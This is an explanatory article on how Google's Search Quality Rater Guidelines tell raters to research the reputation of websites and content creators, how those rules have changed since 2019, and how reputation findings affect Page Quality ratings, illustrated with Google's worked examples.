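# Reputation research in Google's Search Quality Rater Guidelines

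## What search quality raters do

Search quality raters are contract workers who score Google's search results. A rater receives a query and its results, then judges how useful each result is and how good the page behind it is. Google uses the scores to measure how well its search engine works and to test proposed changes before launching them. It publishes the rules for this work in the 182-page *General Guidelines* (2025), better known as the Search Quality Rater Guidelines. This edition is dated 11 September 2025, and Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines*, still described it as current on 2 October 2026.

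In every task that involves a quality rating, Google requires raters to do reputation research before they rate the page. They search for what other people say about the website, and about the author if the website did not create the content itself. The evidence should come from independent sources, which the website or creator under review did not write and does not control. If a website's account of itself conflicts with what reputable independent sources report, raters should believe the independent sources.

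### Who the raters are

Google (2008) wrote on its company blog that trained evaluators rated single results and compared whole result sets side by side, and raters still do both. Google initially kept the raters' manual confidential, but copies leaked in 2008, 2011 and 2012, as Rijo recounts. Google released an abridged version in 2013 and the full text in November 2015.

The number of raters has grown in recent years. *How insights from people around the world make Google Search better*, by Google's public liaison for Search, Sullivan (2020), put it at more than 10,000. Google's short overview of the programme, *Search Quality Rater Guidelines*, gave a figure of about 14,000 in 2022 and about 16,000 in its November 2023 edition. Of those 16,000, roughly 7,000 worked in North America, 4,000 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 4,000 in Asia-Pacific and 1,000 in Latin America, and together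 they spoke more than 80 languages. Google warns that the total varies with operational needs. Rijo was still using the 2023 figure in October 2026, so the best available number is three years old.

Raters work for outside vendors rather than for Google, which supplies their work. Michigan Public's *Google's ghost workers are demanding to be seen by the tech giant* (2023) describes one rater, Partain, who was employed by a subcontractor called Appen. She and her colleagues worked from home and got their assignments straight from Google. Her own tasks concerned advertisements, while colleagues rated search results. A rater writing in Fortune (2024) had earned $14 an hour for almost two years and reported that newer colleagues started at $12 or even $10. Google had once required its vendors to pay at least $15 an hour, but it dropped the rule, saying it wanted to make clear that it was not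 a "joint employer". The manual, which Google writes, also refers raters with certain questions to "your employer/company".

Raters must pass a test on the guidelines before they start. They must also know the language and region they rate for, because they represent ordinary users there and must set aside their own opinions, religious beliefs and politics. Google says a successful Page Quality rater needs experience using the web as an ordinary user, in-depth knowledge of the guidelines, and practice. It does not list subject expertise, which helps explain why reputation research matters so much. A rater without medical training cannot easily tell whether a page about meningitis is accurate, but can find out what doctors and professional societies think of the organisation that published it.

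### What a task looks like

In a typical task described by Sullivan, Google assigns a sample of perhaps a few hundred queries to a group of raters. For each query, they see two versions of the results page, one from the current search engine and one from a version that Google is considering, and they review every page in both. For the query "carrot cake recipe", a rater might consider how easy the instructions are to follow and whether the site has useful extras, such as a calculator for doubling the recipe. The rater would then look up whether the author has cooking credentials, whether other food websites have profiled or cited the author, and whether the author's earlier recipes have earned good reviews.

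In other tasks raters score a single page. They log in to a website run by Google, click a button to acquire a task and read any special instructions. A Page Quality task opens with a few questions that can end it early, for instance if the page did not load. Otherwise the rater records observations in a grid that Google calls a "note pad", sets a slider to the overall rating and explains the choice in a comment box. Raters may release a task if they cannot judge the query, and lack of expertise is one accepted reason. Google's examples include queries about cortisol secretion and a Python programming library.

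Google acknowledges that the work is slow. Its list of frequently asked questions for raters includes the complaint "This takes a long time!" Google replies that the work gets faster with practice and that careful inspection often changes a first impression, for better or worse. It also tells raters not to struggle with each rating, but to give their best one and move on, choosing the lower rating if they cannot decide between two. Both pieces of advice are sensible, but they can conflict, because a search for a site's reputation can go on for as long as the rater is willing to look.

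Google ran 383,605 search quality tests and 62,937 side-by-side experiments with its raters in 2019, according to Sullivan. By 2023, the totals had nearly doubled to 719,326 tests and 124,942 experiments, according to Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing*.

### The Page Quality rating

The Page Quality rating measures how well a page achieves its purpose, regardless of what anyone searched for. It runs from Lowest through Low, Medium and High to Highest, with a half-step between each pair. The rater first works out why the page exists, and gives it Lowest if its purpose is harmful or deceptive. Next the rater checks whether the page could cause harm, or is untrustworthy or spammy, any of which also leads to Lowest. If the page passes both checks, the rater judges how well it achieves its purpose. No type of page ranks above another, so a humour page can score as high as an encyclopedia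 article. Google gives Highest to a page about seasonal flu, for example, because it belongs to an authoritative medical website with a reputation as one of the best of its kind.

To apply the scale, raters need to know what counts as **main content**, which is any part of a page that directly helps it achieve its purpose, such as the converter on a currency converter page. Advertisements and navigation links are not main content. Google expects raters to try out the main content by reading the article, using the calculator, or putting a product in the shopping cart to see whether the cart works.

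The **content creator** is the person or organisation that made the main content, who may differ from the website's owner. When a magazine publishes a journalist's article, the journalist is the content creator, but the magazine is still responsible for the article. On a business's homepage, the website counts as its own creator. A forum thread has many creators, and readers may know them only by their usernames. The distinction affects how much research a rater has to do. For the magazine article, the rater has to check the reputations of both the magazine and the journalist, because one may be good even if the other is not.

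**YMYL**, short for "Your Money or Your Life", covers topics such as health, finance and voting, on which bad information can do serious harm. Google treats the category as a spectrum. Tsunami evacuation routes are clearly YMYL, music award winners are not, and weather forecasts fall somewhere in between. For doubtful cases, Google suggests that a topic is probably not YMYL if most people would be content to ask their friends about it. Raters should apply the strictest standards to pages on clear YMYL topics and judge the reputation of such websites by what experts in the field think of them.

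**E-E-A-T** stands for experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust. Experience means first-hand acquaintance with the topic, expertise means knowledge or skill, and authoritativeness means being known as a go-to source. To illustrate expertise, Google asks whether a reader would trust house rewiring advice from a skilled electrician or from an antique homes enthusiast who knows nothing about wiring. Trust is the most important of the four, and the other three serve mainly as evidence for it and cannot replace it. A page that carries out a financial scam has low E-E-A-T even if its creator is highly experienced, expert and the leading authority on running scams.

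### The Needs Met rating

The Needs Met rating measures how well a result serves the person searching. The rater first decides what the searcher probably wanted, based on the query and, where it matters, the searcher's location, and then rates how fully the result provides it. Google gives worked examples for each level, a few of which appear below.

| Rating | Query | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
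| Fully Meets | amazon | Amazon's website | The searcher clearly wants this one site |
| Highly Meets | mentos and coke death | A fact-checking page that calls the rumour false | It gives a credible explanation and history |
| Moderately Meets | emperor penguin | A 14-second video of a baby penguin | It is cute and on topic, but there is little to it |
| Slightly Meets | britney spears | A 2006 article about her filing for divorce | The news is very old |
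| Fails to Meet | batman, from a user in California | Information on a Turkish city called Batman | Almost nobody there would want the city |

Most queries cannot have a Fully Meets result at all, because different people want different things from the same words.

A result can rate well on one scale and poorly on the other. For the query "how many octaves on a guitar", Google shows a result that gives the number of octaves on a piano. The page is a good one about pianos and deserves a Page Quality rating between Medium+ and High, but the result doesn't answer the query. Poor quality can also make an on-topic result unhelpful. Google judges an article about the symptoms of dehydration unhelpful to someone searching for those symptoms if it lacks any evidence of medical expertise and could mislead. A result from an untrustworthy page cannot earn Highly Meets unless the user searched for that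 particular website, which should then appear however poor it is.

Judgements about the source affect both the quality and usefulness scores of a page, so a rater who misjudges who is behind it may get both wrong.

### What the ratings affect

No single rating moves a page up or down in Google's results. Google says this is because people could never rate every page on the web. Together, the ratings measure how well the search engine works and help improve it by supplying examples of helpful and unhelpful results. Google usually denies only that ratings "directly" affect ranking, and court records have shown, as Rijo notes, that ratings are part of the data used to train the ranking systems. Website owners who study the manual for tips also have reason to be cautious. John Mueller of Google said in May 2026 that the guidelines are "not a guide for search ranking", according to Search Engine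 Roundtable's *Google* (2026).

Averaging thousands of ratings will probably make the effect of one careless rating negligible, but it won't correct a mistake that many raters share. If most raters skipped the search for independent sources, or relied on the same poor one, the average would still contain the error.

### Lateral reading

Reputation research closely resembles what education researchers call lateral reading, which means leaving an unfamiliar page to find out from other sources who is behind it and whether to trust it. The alternative, vertical reading, means staying on the page and studying it closely for signs of quality. In *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*, Wineburg and McGrew (2018) observed professional fact checkers and concluded that the checkers "learned most about a site by leaving it", as quoted in a Charleston Southern University library guide.

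Google's raters have to examine the website itself and also search elsewhere. They spend a few minutes on the main content and use the website's "About us" page as a starting point. This is slower than the fact checkers' habit of leaving a page almost at once, but raters must judge the quality of the content, such as whether a recipe is clear or a video is well made, as well as whether to believe it.

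Raters now also evaluate AI Overviews, which are answers that an AI model writes and Google shows above its search results, often with links to sources. Google added examples of them to the guidelines in September 2025 and called the change a "minor update", according to Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*. Google is also automating some of the judging. Its job notice *Senior Software Engineer, Search AI Rater Quality* (2026) is for an engineer to build AI-based raters that find faults in its AI search products. A person who rates a generative answer still has to decide which sources to believe, often several for a single paragraph, even though the answer may sound equally confident about all of them. The guidelines have long told people how to make that decision, so they may also be useful to those who train and audit such raters.

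## What the guidelines tell raters to search for

Section 3.3 of the guidelines covers reputation research in about four pages. Google requires raters to do this research even when a page looks fine. A fraudulent page can look fine too, and often raters can detect the fraud only by searching elsewhere.

Raters must research reputation on the topic of the page. For a page that gives medical information, they check the reputation of both the website and the content creator on medical topics. A website that is good for funny videos may be a bad source of financial advice, so raters can't research a large website's reputation once and apply the result to every page on it.

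Raters also use the research to learn what a website or creator is best known for. Readers may value a newspaper for its investigations, a satire site for its humor and a food blogger for good recipes. This matters for the rating because raters should not mark down a satire site for lacking investigative reporters.

### How to search

Raters begin by finding the website's homepage, usually by clicking the logo at the top of the page. If the page has no link to the homepage, they delete everything after ".com" or a similar ending from the page's address. Some pages have two plausible homepages, and Google tells raters to use whichever offers more information about the page. A calendar page on Yahoo Finance, for instance, might belong to Yahoo Finance or to Yahoo as a whole. For a page of facts and figures about Harvard Medical School, Google chooses the medical school's homepage over the university's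 because the logo on the page leads there.

Raters also identify the content creator, if different from the website. On social media, the creator is whoever runs the account, and a username is enough to identify them. Many companies and people publish in several places. A newspaper may have a website, a video channel and social media accounts, and an expert may write research papers, a blog and short posts. In such cases, raters research the company or person behind them all.

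Google then uses IBM as an example and suggests trying one or more of four search queries, which it writes in square brackets.

| Query | What it looks for |
|---|---|
| [ibm -site:ibm.com] | Pages about IBM outside IBM's own website |
| ["ibm.com" -site:ibm.com] | Pages elsewhere that mention the website's address |
| [ibm reviews -site:ibm.com] | Reviews of IBM on other websites |
| ["ibm.com" reviews -site:ibm.com] | Reviews elsewhere that mention the address |

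The minus sign before "site:" excludes results from the website under review. The quotation marks restrict the search to the exact address, which helps when a business has a common name.

Each of these queries excludes only one website. IBM's official social media pages will still appear, and Google warns that they are not independent sources, since IBM maintains them. The same goes for a press release that another website has reprinted. In the Harvard example, a rater who excluded only the medical school's address would still see pages from the rest of the university. Raters have to work out who wrote each remaining result, and Google links to a Wikipedia article on identifying independent sources to help them.

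Raters then look through the results for articles, expert recommendations and other credible information that people have written about the website. Google also suggests the query [ibm site:en.wikipedia.org], which searches only the English Wikipedia. News and encyclopedia articles may mention awards, controversies or other things relevant to reputation. Some articles carry a notice that their content is disputed or out of date, in which case raters may need to look further.

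Finally, raters check that the information they found is suitable for judging the website. On YMYL topics, it should come from sources with expertise in the topic. Many positive customer reviews can show that an online pharmacy delivers on time, but not that its advice on drug interactions is correct.

### Which sources count

Google lists news articles, Wikipedia articles, blog posts, magazine articles, forum discussions and ratings from independent organisations as possible "great sources of reputation information". It does not rank them. The most important evidence depends on whom or what the rater is judging.

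| Website or creator | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|
| Website on a YMYL topic | What experts in the field think of it, especially recommendations from professional societies |
| News website | Prestigious awards, or a history of high-quality original reporting |
| Shop or other business | Many detailed and trustworthy customer reviews, or credible reports of fraud |
| Charity | News reports and the findings of charity watchdogs |
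| Journalist, scientist or other professional | Degrees, citations, expert co-authors, the opinion of peers and sometimes employment history |
| Influencer | Biographical details, news articles and comments by other influencers in the field |
| Ordinary person posting online | Comments by other users, including those on the page itself |

The entry for charities comes from one of Google's worked examples, and the others come from its general rules.

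Raters should ignore traffic statistics, such as those on Similarweb, because the number of visitors doesn't show whether a website deserves them. More generally, Google wants information "written by a person or organization, not statistics or other machine-compiled information". That wording dates from December 2022 or earlier, and section 3.3 still does not mention summaries written by AI. A rater who searches for reviews of a company may now see an AI Overview above the results. The rule most naturally means that the overview doesn't count as reputation information, since a machine compiled it, but that the pages it links to might.

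Wikipedia matters more in practice than its place in the list suggests. Google gives seven examples of reputation information, and all four positive ones rely on a Wikipedia article. One concerns the website of the Cleveland Clinic, which Wikipedia ranks among the top four hospitals in the United States. Raters can confirm this ranking from the news articles in Wikipedia's references. Google concludes that users can trust the website's medical information.

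That conclusion is probably right, but the example sets a looser standard than the rule for YMYL topics. Under the rule, raters should find out what medical experts think of the website as a source of medical information. A hospital ranking is mainly about hospitals, and an excellent hospital could still publish careless web pages. In another example, Google treats kernel.org as having a positive reputation because Wikipedia describes it as a main repository for the source code of the Linux operating system. That description establishes the site's purpose, which matters for a technical archive, but it isn't an opinion of how well the site serves that purpose. Raters who learn mainly from the examples may conclude that a favourable Wikipedia article is enough.

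### Customer reviews

Reviews can help raters judge websites that sell things, but they are easy to fake. Google reminds raters that anyone can write one, including the website's owner or someone the business has hired, and asks them to be sceptical of both praise and complaints. Raters should find as many reviews as possible, because a few reviews are weak evidence. Large companies receive thousands, and it is normal for some to be negative.

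Raters must read the reviews, not just count the stars. A rude clerk or one late parcel does not amount to a bad reputation, but credible reports of fraud or financial wrongdoing are evidence of an extremely negative one. A few convincing accounts may be enough to show that a shop is dishonest, so the number of reviews matters most when a rater is deciding whether a shop is good.

Google illustrates this with a website selling a children's jungle gym, which it calls "a perfectly fine-looking store". The business had a very low rating on a review site, a news article reported financial fraud, and customers on several other websites described sending money and receiving nothing. The case is convincing because different kinds of sources agree. A competitor could post false reviews, but would find it much harder to plant a false news report as well.

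### People who publish online

Google expects raters to find the most information about people who publish as part of their profession. Journalists, scientists and academics often need online credibility to succeed, so their qualifications and careers tend to be publicly documented. Raters can often find information about influencers who earn money on social media too, though it may be less formal.

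Ordinary people who post on forums or social media are harder to research. Google says raters may find informal evidence on the page itself, in what other users say about the person. Other users are at least separate from the person they discuss, and regulars on an aquarium forum probably know whose advice to follow. But comments are weaker evidence than an outside source, because the person's friends may post praise and some platforms let people delete comments on their own posts.

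The four suggested queries all start from a company with its own website, which the rater can exclude from the results. None is designed for a person. A search for a journalist's name may bring up other people with the same name, along with profiles that the journalist wrote for several employers. Sorting these out is probably slower than researching IBM, and Google gives less help with it.

### When a search finds nothing

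Large websites, well-known creators and people who publish professionally can be expected to have some reputation information, but many small websites have little or none. Google tells raters that this lack does not indicate high or low quality, since many local businesses and community groups rely on word of mouth. The same applies to ordinary people who post about their own lives, often under a username to protect their privacy.

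Raters who find no reputation information must pay extra attention to the other parts of the Page Quality rating, especially on YMYL topics. They might look harder at whether the content is accurate, or whether the website explains who is responsible for it. Google doesn't say what to conclude when a website claims to be large but raters can't find any outside information about it. A careful rater would presumably be suspicious, because Google says large websites should have a reputation to find.

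### Two of Google's examples

In Google's example, a rater researching the website of the *Christian Science Monitor*, an American newspaper, searches for [csmonitor.com -site:csmonitor.com]. The rater finds the newspaper's Wikipedia article, which mentions several prestigious awards, and can infer from this that the website has a positive reputation.

The awards went to the newspaper, but Google lets raters apply them to its website because reputation research covers both a website and the organisation it represents. Journalism awards are also the right kind of evidence for a news website. They would be much weaker evidence for a page of medical advice on the same website, because a rater would need to know what doctors thought of it.

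The other example is an unnamed organisation "serving the hospitalized veteran community". Google shows raters four negative reports and says that news sites and charity watchdogs have published many detailed articles describing fraud and financial mishandling at the organisation. Google considers this an extremely negative reputation, which is enough to justify the Lowest rating.

This charity example shows why raters have to look at sources outside the page. A dishonest charity can describe its work as movingly as an honest one, and donors rarely see where their money goes, so even their sincere praise proves little. But journalists and watchdogs can examine a charity's accounts. The number and detail of their reports also matter, since almost any large organisation has attracted some criticism.

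In May 2019, Google showed raters how to find such reports with a screenshot labelled as a search for scams related to the organisation. The current example gives the four negative reports without that search, and none of the four standard queries includes a word such as "scam" or "fraud". A rater who searched only for the charity's name might have to read a lot of neutral or friendly coverage before finding the negative reports. But searching for scams brings up complaints about almost anyone, so the rater would have to judge how serious and well supported they were.

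### How the rules have changed

Google has revised its advice on reputation several times. In 2019 the rules were in section 2.6. The text of 16 May 2019 is in the records of the US House of Representatives because Genius Media Group attached it to a statement for an antitrust subcommittee. On 5 December 2019 Google reissued these rules almost unchanged, adding only that a history of high-quality original reporting is evidence of a good reputation, alongside awards. Google replaced that edition on 14 October 2020, according to Search Engine Land's *Google search quality guidelines update expand YMYL category, defines lowest quality content* (2021).

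The next change Google singled out came on 19 October 2021, when its change log listed "refreshed guidance" on researching reputation. By December 2022, Google had moved the rules to section 3.3 and rewritten them again (Google, 2022). The opening passages of that edition, including the requirement to research reputation for every Page Quality task, are the same in the current one.

| Subject | 2019 | October 2021 | September 2025 |
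|---|---|---|---|
| When to do the research | For all websites | For all websites and creators, as far as an established reputation can be found | For every Page Quality task |
| Matching evidence to the topic | Expert opinion where a page needs a high level of expertise | Expert opinion on YMYL topics, plus a separate step to check that the evidence is suitable | The same, plus a general rule to research reputation for the topic of the page |
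| Review sites to try | Yelp, Better Business Bureau, Amazon and Google Shopping | None named | None named |
| Example of a prestigious award | Pulitzer Prize | None named | None named |
| Searching for a person | Try the person's name or alias | Try the person's name or alias | No query suggested |
| Finding nothing | Not a bad sign for a small organisation | Not a bad sign for a small organisation | Neither good nor bad for small websites or ordinary people, but look harder at everything else |

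When Google added the qualification about an established reputation, it kept the statement that reputation research is necessary for all websites and extended it to content creators. Search Engine Journal's *5 New Google Quality Rater Guidelines Updates & Why They Matter* (2021), by the search consultant Lily Ray, mistakenly reported that Google had removed the statement. The qualification was awkward because a rater can't know whether a reputation exists without searching for it. The current rule avoids this problem by requiring a search every time and explaining separately what to do if it finds nothing.

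Google also made the advice less specific. Its 2019 examples named the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* and *U.S. News & World Report*, and noted that the *Christian Science Monitor* had won seven Pulitzer Prizes. By October 2021, Google had replaced these details with "reputable" articles and "several prestigious awards". The names of the review sites, including Google's own shopping service, disappeared in either the October 2020 or the October 2021 edition. Search Engine Journal reported that Google's Sullivan described the 2021 changes only as "refreshed and modernized guidance". One likely reason for removing the names is that raters work all over the world, and an American business bureau is little use to someone rating Indonesian shops.

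But raters lost some useful advice along with the names. In 2019, Google explained that the Better Business Bureau, a nonprofit that rates businesses and charities, sometimes rated a company highly because it had very little information about the company. Very low ratings usually followed several unresolved complaints. A rater who knew this would check what a score was based on. The 2019 edition also linked to two newspaper articles about fake reviews, and those links are gone too. Raters still learn that reviews can be fake, but they get less help recognising them.

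Google used to tell raters that some website owners had read the guidelines and were writing "reviews" of their own on review sites. Publishing the guidelines has this drawback because dishonest owners can learn what raters will look for. At some point after October 2021, Google also dropped the statement that some owners had read the guidelines, though it still says that owners might write reviews. However, it has tightened the standard for good reviews. In 2019, a large number of positive reviews counted as evidence of a good reputation, but now the reviews must also be detailed and trustworthy.

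The 2019 and 2021 lists of rating factors included a promise that raters would receive links to help with reputation research. The 2025 list has no such promise, although the rating website may still supply the links.

Since December 2022, Google has mostly revised parts of the guidelines other than reputation research. Google (2023) said its November 2023 revision involved no "major or foundational shifts". Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gain 11 New Pages* reported that the January 2025 change log mainly concerned spam and the Needs Met rating. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (2025) reported that the September 2025 edition introduced new YMYL definitions and the examples of AI Overviews. None of these summaries mentions a change to reputation research.

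### Whether raters should still trust outside sources

Google has kept its instruction to believe independent sources over a website's own claims, but raters could easily miss it. In 2019, the instruction appeared both in a general section on understanding websites and in the rules for reputation research, where Google told raters to "trust the external sources". By October 2021, it remained only in the general section.

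The 2025 guidelines still include the rule on which account to believe when two conflict, and it now also covers what content creators say about themselves. The rule is in section 2.5, seven pages before the reputation rules begin, and neither section 3.3 nor section 3.4, which covers E-E-A-T, repeats it. In section 3.3, Google tells raters to be sceptical of what websites claim about themselves, particularly where there is a clear conflict of interest, and not to accept the claims without further verification. This is good advice, but it doesn't settle which account to believe, so a rater who looked up only the reputation rules in the middle of a task would not find the answer.

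The instruction applies only to "reputable" independent sources, so raters have to judge the outside source as well. Google gives them no separate procedure for this. If a blogger accuses a shop of fraud, a rater could research the blogger, then the people who vouch for the blogger, and so on without end. Raters probably stop at a name they already trust, such as a major newspaper or a medical society. That is reasonable, but their findings then depend partly on which names they know.

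### Limits of the method

Raters do their reputation research on Google, the search engine they are helping to evaluate. In 2019 Google encouraged them to become "an expert in Google search". It now says only "an expert in search", but it still tells them to run the four queries on Google. It neither suggests nor forbids using another search engine.

This could hide some of Google's own mistakes. Suppose a company has paid for flattering articles, and Google ranks them above a newspaper's investigation into the company. A rater who reads only the first few results will think well of the company and may rate its pages too highly. Other raters who run the same query will probably see similar results and make the same mistake. Google would then take the high ratings as a sign that its search engine works well.

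The problem is limited because the search Google is testing usually differs from the search a rater runs to check a source. If Google ranks recipes badly, it may still find articles about a recipe website well. Raters can also go straight to a source they know, as they do when they search only Wikipedia. The risk is greatest for companies that work hard to control the search results for their name, and these are often the companies that most need checking.

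Reputation research also depends on someone having written about the website, and coverage varies by country and language. Google's sample query searches the English Wikipedia, and most of its seven examples are American, but many raters work in languages with far fewer news and encyclopedia articles. A small-town clinic may give excellent advice that no medical society has had reason to recommend.

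The rule that finding nothing is neither good nor bad protects such websites. Without it, raters would favour large and famous organisations even more than they probably do already. But the rule also protects dishonest websites that are too new to have attracted complaints. When a search finds nothing, raters have to rely on studying the page itself, which professional fact checkers avoid. For a shop, Google asks them to check the contact details and the policies on payment, exchanges and returns. Those checks will catch only careless fraudsters, because a careful one can copy this information from an honest shop.

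## How a reputation finding changes the rating

Reputation research can settle a Page Quality rating by itself, but only if the reputation is extremely bad. A good reputation can raise a page's rating, provided nothing is seriously wrong with the page.

### Where reputation enters the rating

Raters check a page's purpose first, then its potential for harm, then how well it achieves its purpose. Google calls the first two checks a screening process, and a page that fails either one gets the Lowest rating whatever its other merits. Reputation can matter at every stage. News reports might reveal that a product review site exists only to sell one company's pills, which is a deceptive purpose. Customers might report that a shop defrauded them, which makes it untrustworthy. Experts might recommend a medical website, which counts in its favour at the last stage. A rater who researches reputation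 last risks screening the page without the most useful evidence.

Reputation is also part of the evidence for E-E-A-T. Raters can judge E-E-A-T by what the website or creator says about itself, what others say about it, and what the page shows.

A website's account of itself is only a starting point, but it can reveal problems that affect the rating. One of Google's examples is an article about switching babies from breast milk to whole milk. At the bottom of the page, the owner describes the site as a blog that helps parents make informed decisions. But in the terms of use, the owner says that an AI model might have partly written some of the articles, and that they are for AI enthusiasts and not the general public. Google rates the page Lowest, and a rater could reach that rating without leaving the website.

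The page itself can be good evidence of skill. A video of someone styling hair shows whether they can do it, and viewers' comments may confirm it. The page is weaker evidence for medical or financial advice, because a well-written article can contain errors that an ordinary reader cannot see.

Google wants these judgements to overlap, so one finding can count twice. In one example, Google rates health information on a hospital's website Highest because the website has a very positive reputation and very high E-E-A-T. The only evidence it cites for either reason is the hospital's national ranking, taken from Wikipedia. If that ranking were a poor guide to the hospital's web pages, both reasons would fail.

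### The rule at each level

Google sets a reputation standard for each of the five main ratings.

| Rating | Reputation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Extremely negative, such as credible reports of fraud or criminal behaviour | Requires Lowest for every page on the website |
| Low | Mildly negative, but not malicious or financially fraudulent | Calls for Low |
| Medium | Neither especially positive nor especially negative | Fits Medium if the content and E-E-A-T are adequate |
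| High | Positive for the topic of the page | Can justify High |
| Highest | Very positive for the topic, such as being one of the best sources online | Can justify Highest |

For non-YMYL topics, Google also accepts popularity, user engagement and user reviews as evidence of reputation. For example, it rates a page of ball gown wedding dresses Highest partly because the page is on a very popular wedding planning website. This seems to conflict with its instruction to ignore traffic statistics. Presumably, raters can call a website reputable because many people know and like it, but not because of its traffic statistics.

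On paper, one strong point is enough for High, just as one fault is enough for Low. When a page has both, the fault usually wins. Google's examples of broken and missing pages show how far reputation can carry a page:

- A page on a reputable Michigan newspaper's website loaded with no content and no explanation. Google rates it Low.
- A well-known shop's error page explained the problem but offered no help beyond a link to the homepage. Google rates it Medium.
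- A publication famous for its cartoons put an original cartoon and a search box on its error page. Google allows High+ to Highest, and cites the publication's reputation for cartoons.

All three organisations had good reputations, but only the cartoon page had equally good main content. In October 2026, Google also stressed the importance of main content in its advice for website owners by adding an explanation of how raters judge it, as Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Updates Helpful Content Page With Main Content & EOT/SA*.

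Google doesn't make it entirely clear how to rate a page with both strengths and a fault. It says that a single Low attribute is enough for a Low rating, but it also describes Medium pages that combine signs of high quality with one sign of low quality. For example, a forum thread on washing ballet shoes gets Medium because the dancers' first-hand experience makes up for the distracting clutter around it. Google does say that a positive reputation can't make up for a lack of the E-E-A-T that a page's purpose needs. But if a shop has excellent pages and a mildly negative reputation, two careful raters could reasonably choose different ratings.

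### Why a good reputation cannot rescue a bad page

An extremely negative reputation leads to the Lowest rating, however good the page is. A harmful page also gets that rating, even if its reputation is excellent. Google tells raters to give Lowest to any page with harmfully misleading information, "regardless of the source". Raters must check for harm even on the websites of governments, academic institutions, charities and reputable online shops. The creator's expertise or life experience makes no difference to this check.

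This asymmetry makes sense. A shop's record of keeping customers' money is a reason to avoid all of its pages. A newspaper's awards make its next article more likely to be accurate, but the article could still be false. Trusting a fraudulent shop also does more harm than never hearing of a good one, because the buyer loses money in the first case and can usually buy elsewhere in the second.

Raters may also give a Lowest rating without proof if they strongly suspect that a page is a scam, partly because proving it could mean becoming a victim. If something looks wrong and they find no reputation information to confirm it, they should explore the site carefully, and leave at once if they see a pattern of deception or feel unsafe. Google acknowledges that an odd page on an unknown website is sometimes harmless, but a hurried rater could still give an honest, clumsily made website the same rating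 as a fraud.

### A shop that takes money and sends nothing

The website selling children's jungle gyms looks like an ordinary shop. A rater who studied only the page would probably conclude that its purpose is to sell play equipment, find nothing harmful, and then test the shopping cart. If the product descriptions and contact details were adequate, the rater might give the page a Medium or even a High rating.

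The page fails at the screening stage because of what the rater finds in reputation research. The rater believes the customers' complaints and the news report of fraud over the shop's account of itself. Google's guidelines assign Lowest to every page on the website, even a harmless page of assembly instructions, so the rater doesn't have to weigh attractive photographs against the complaints.

The rating depends on what customers complained about. A long record of poor service without fraud might count as a mildly negative reputation and lead to a Low rating.

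Google gives the same rating to an eyewear shop that swindled customers and physically threatened people who complained. Wikipedia and the *New York Times* had both described its behaviour, so a short search would have revealed this.

### A harmful claim on a hospital's website

Suppose a famous hospital published an article claiming that lemons cure cancer, which is one of Google's examples of a claim that contradicts expert consensus. The article passes the first check because its purpose is to inform patients, but it fails the second because a patient who believed it might put off treatment. The rater gives it Lowest regardless of the hospital's awards or whether the author was lying or sincerely mistaken.

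Unlike the jungle gym shop's pages, the hospital's other articles could still earn Highest, because the harm is in this page and not in the hospital's general conduct.

Few raters would miss the claim about lemons, but a wrong dose or an outdated treatment is much harder to spot, and the hospital's name would make most people less suspicious. Google tells raters who are unsure to look for trustworthy sources and expert consensus, but only as far as the task time allows.

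Google's examples do little to encourage raters to check a page's claims. Its explanation for rating the page about seasonal flu Highest does not mention comparing the page with medical guidance. A rater who learned from that example could give Highest to a dangerous page on a good website. Reputation research quickly shows whom to trust in general, but it can't replace checking a claim that could hurt someone.

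Mild inaccuracies on an informational page are evidence for a Low rating, and Google considers a mistake about a celebrity's height too trivial to be harmful. An inspiring personal story about voting for the first time could earn a Highest rating, but the page gets Lowest if the writer gives the wrong date or place to vote, even through carelessness.

### A club that nobody has written about

A village running club, for example, has a small website that lists its meeting times. The page has a helpful purpose and is unlikely to harm anyone. The rater searches for the club and finds nothing outside its own website. Finding nothing does not raise or lower the page's rating.

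The rater therefore relies on the page. The running club is the authority on when it meets, just as Google treats a fish and chip restaurant as the go-to source for information about itself. Google rates the restaurant's "about us" page High for its content and E-E-A-T, without citing any reputation. The club's page could also earn High if members had put some effort into it, perhaps by adding original photographs and descriptions of their routes. A bare list of dates would probably get Medium. Google allows even a Highest rating without reputation information, but the club would need to have outstanding content or be a uniquely trusted source.

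The lack of outside evidence would matter more if visitors had to place more trust in the club. If it took membership fees online but gave too little contact or customer service information, the rater should give the page a Low rating. If it advised people with heart conditions on how to train, the rater would have to look for medical expertise, because a keen runner's good intentions would not be enough.

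Unknown clubs do have a small disadvantage when raters can't decide between two ratings, because raters then choose the lower one. Praise in a newspaper might earn a famous club the higher rating, but the village club has no such praise.

### Borrowed reputations

Raters should give the Lowest rating to pages that involve site reputation abuse, in which a trusted website publishes another party's content mainly because the website already ranks well in search. Google's examples include a medical site with a page about the "best casinos" and an educational site with sponsored reviews of payday loans.

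One of Google's examples is an article about a supplement on a news website. The article has a banner labeling it as sponsored and a disclaimer that paying advertisers write such pieces without the editorial team. Google still rates it Lowest because the supplement's maker wrote what looks like an independent review, and readers could mistake it for the newspaper's own work despite the disclaimer. A rater who researched only the newspaper might find awards and rate the article High. Researching the supplement's maker as well should prevent that mistake.

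Google treats plenty of outside content as legitimate, including syndicated news, opinion columns, forums, and advertising features that a publication promotes to its own readers. Whether content is legitimate depends on why the website published it, which a rater cannot see. Raters have to look for clues, such as whether the page would surprise regular readers or whether the same text appears on many other sites. Two similar advertising features could deserve very different ratings, and the rater might have no reliable way to tell them apart.

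Spammers sometimes use a good website without its owner's permission. Google gives the example of a page on the U.S. Green Building Council's website that repeats "Buy Xanax" over and over, with a link. The spammers hoped the page would rank well because the rest of the website was good. Raters should give it Lowest, and the page's content is enough to justify that rating.

Expired domain abuse is harder to detect. Someone buys an abandoned web address and fills it with low-value content, hoping to inherit the old site's reputation. Google gives the example of ruralschools.org, which once belonged to a group called Organizations Concerned for Rural Education but had become a site about the Hong Kong lottery.

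Reputation research could mislead a rater here, because old articles praising the education group may still mention the web address. Google tells raters to notice when an address doesn't fit the content, then look up earlier versions of the website in the Internet Archive, which keeps copies of old web pages. If the new owner is exploiting the old name, the page gets the Lowest rating.

### Faked reputations

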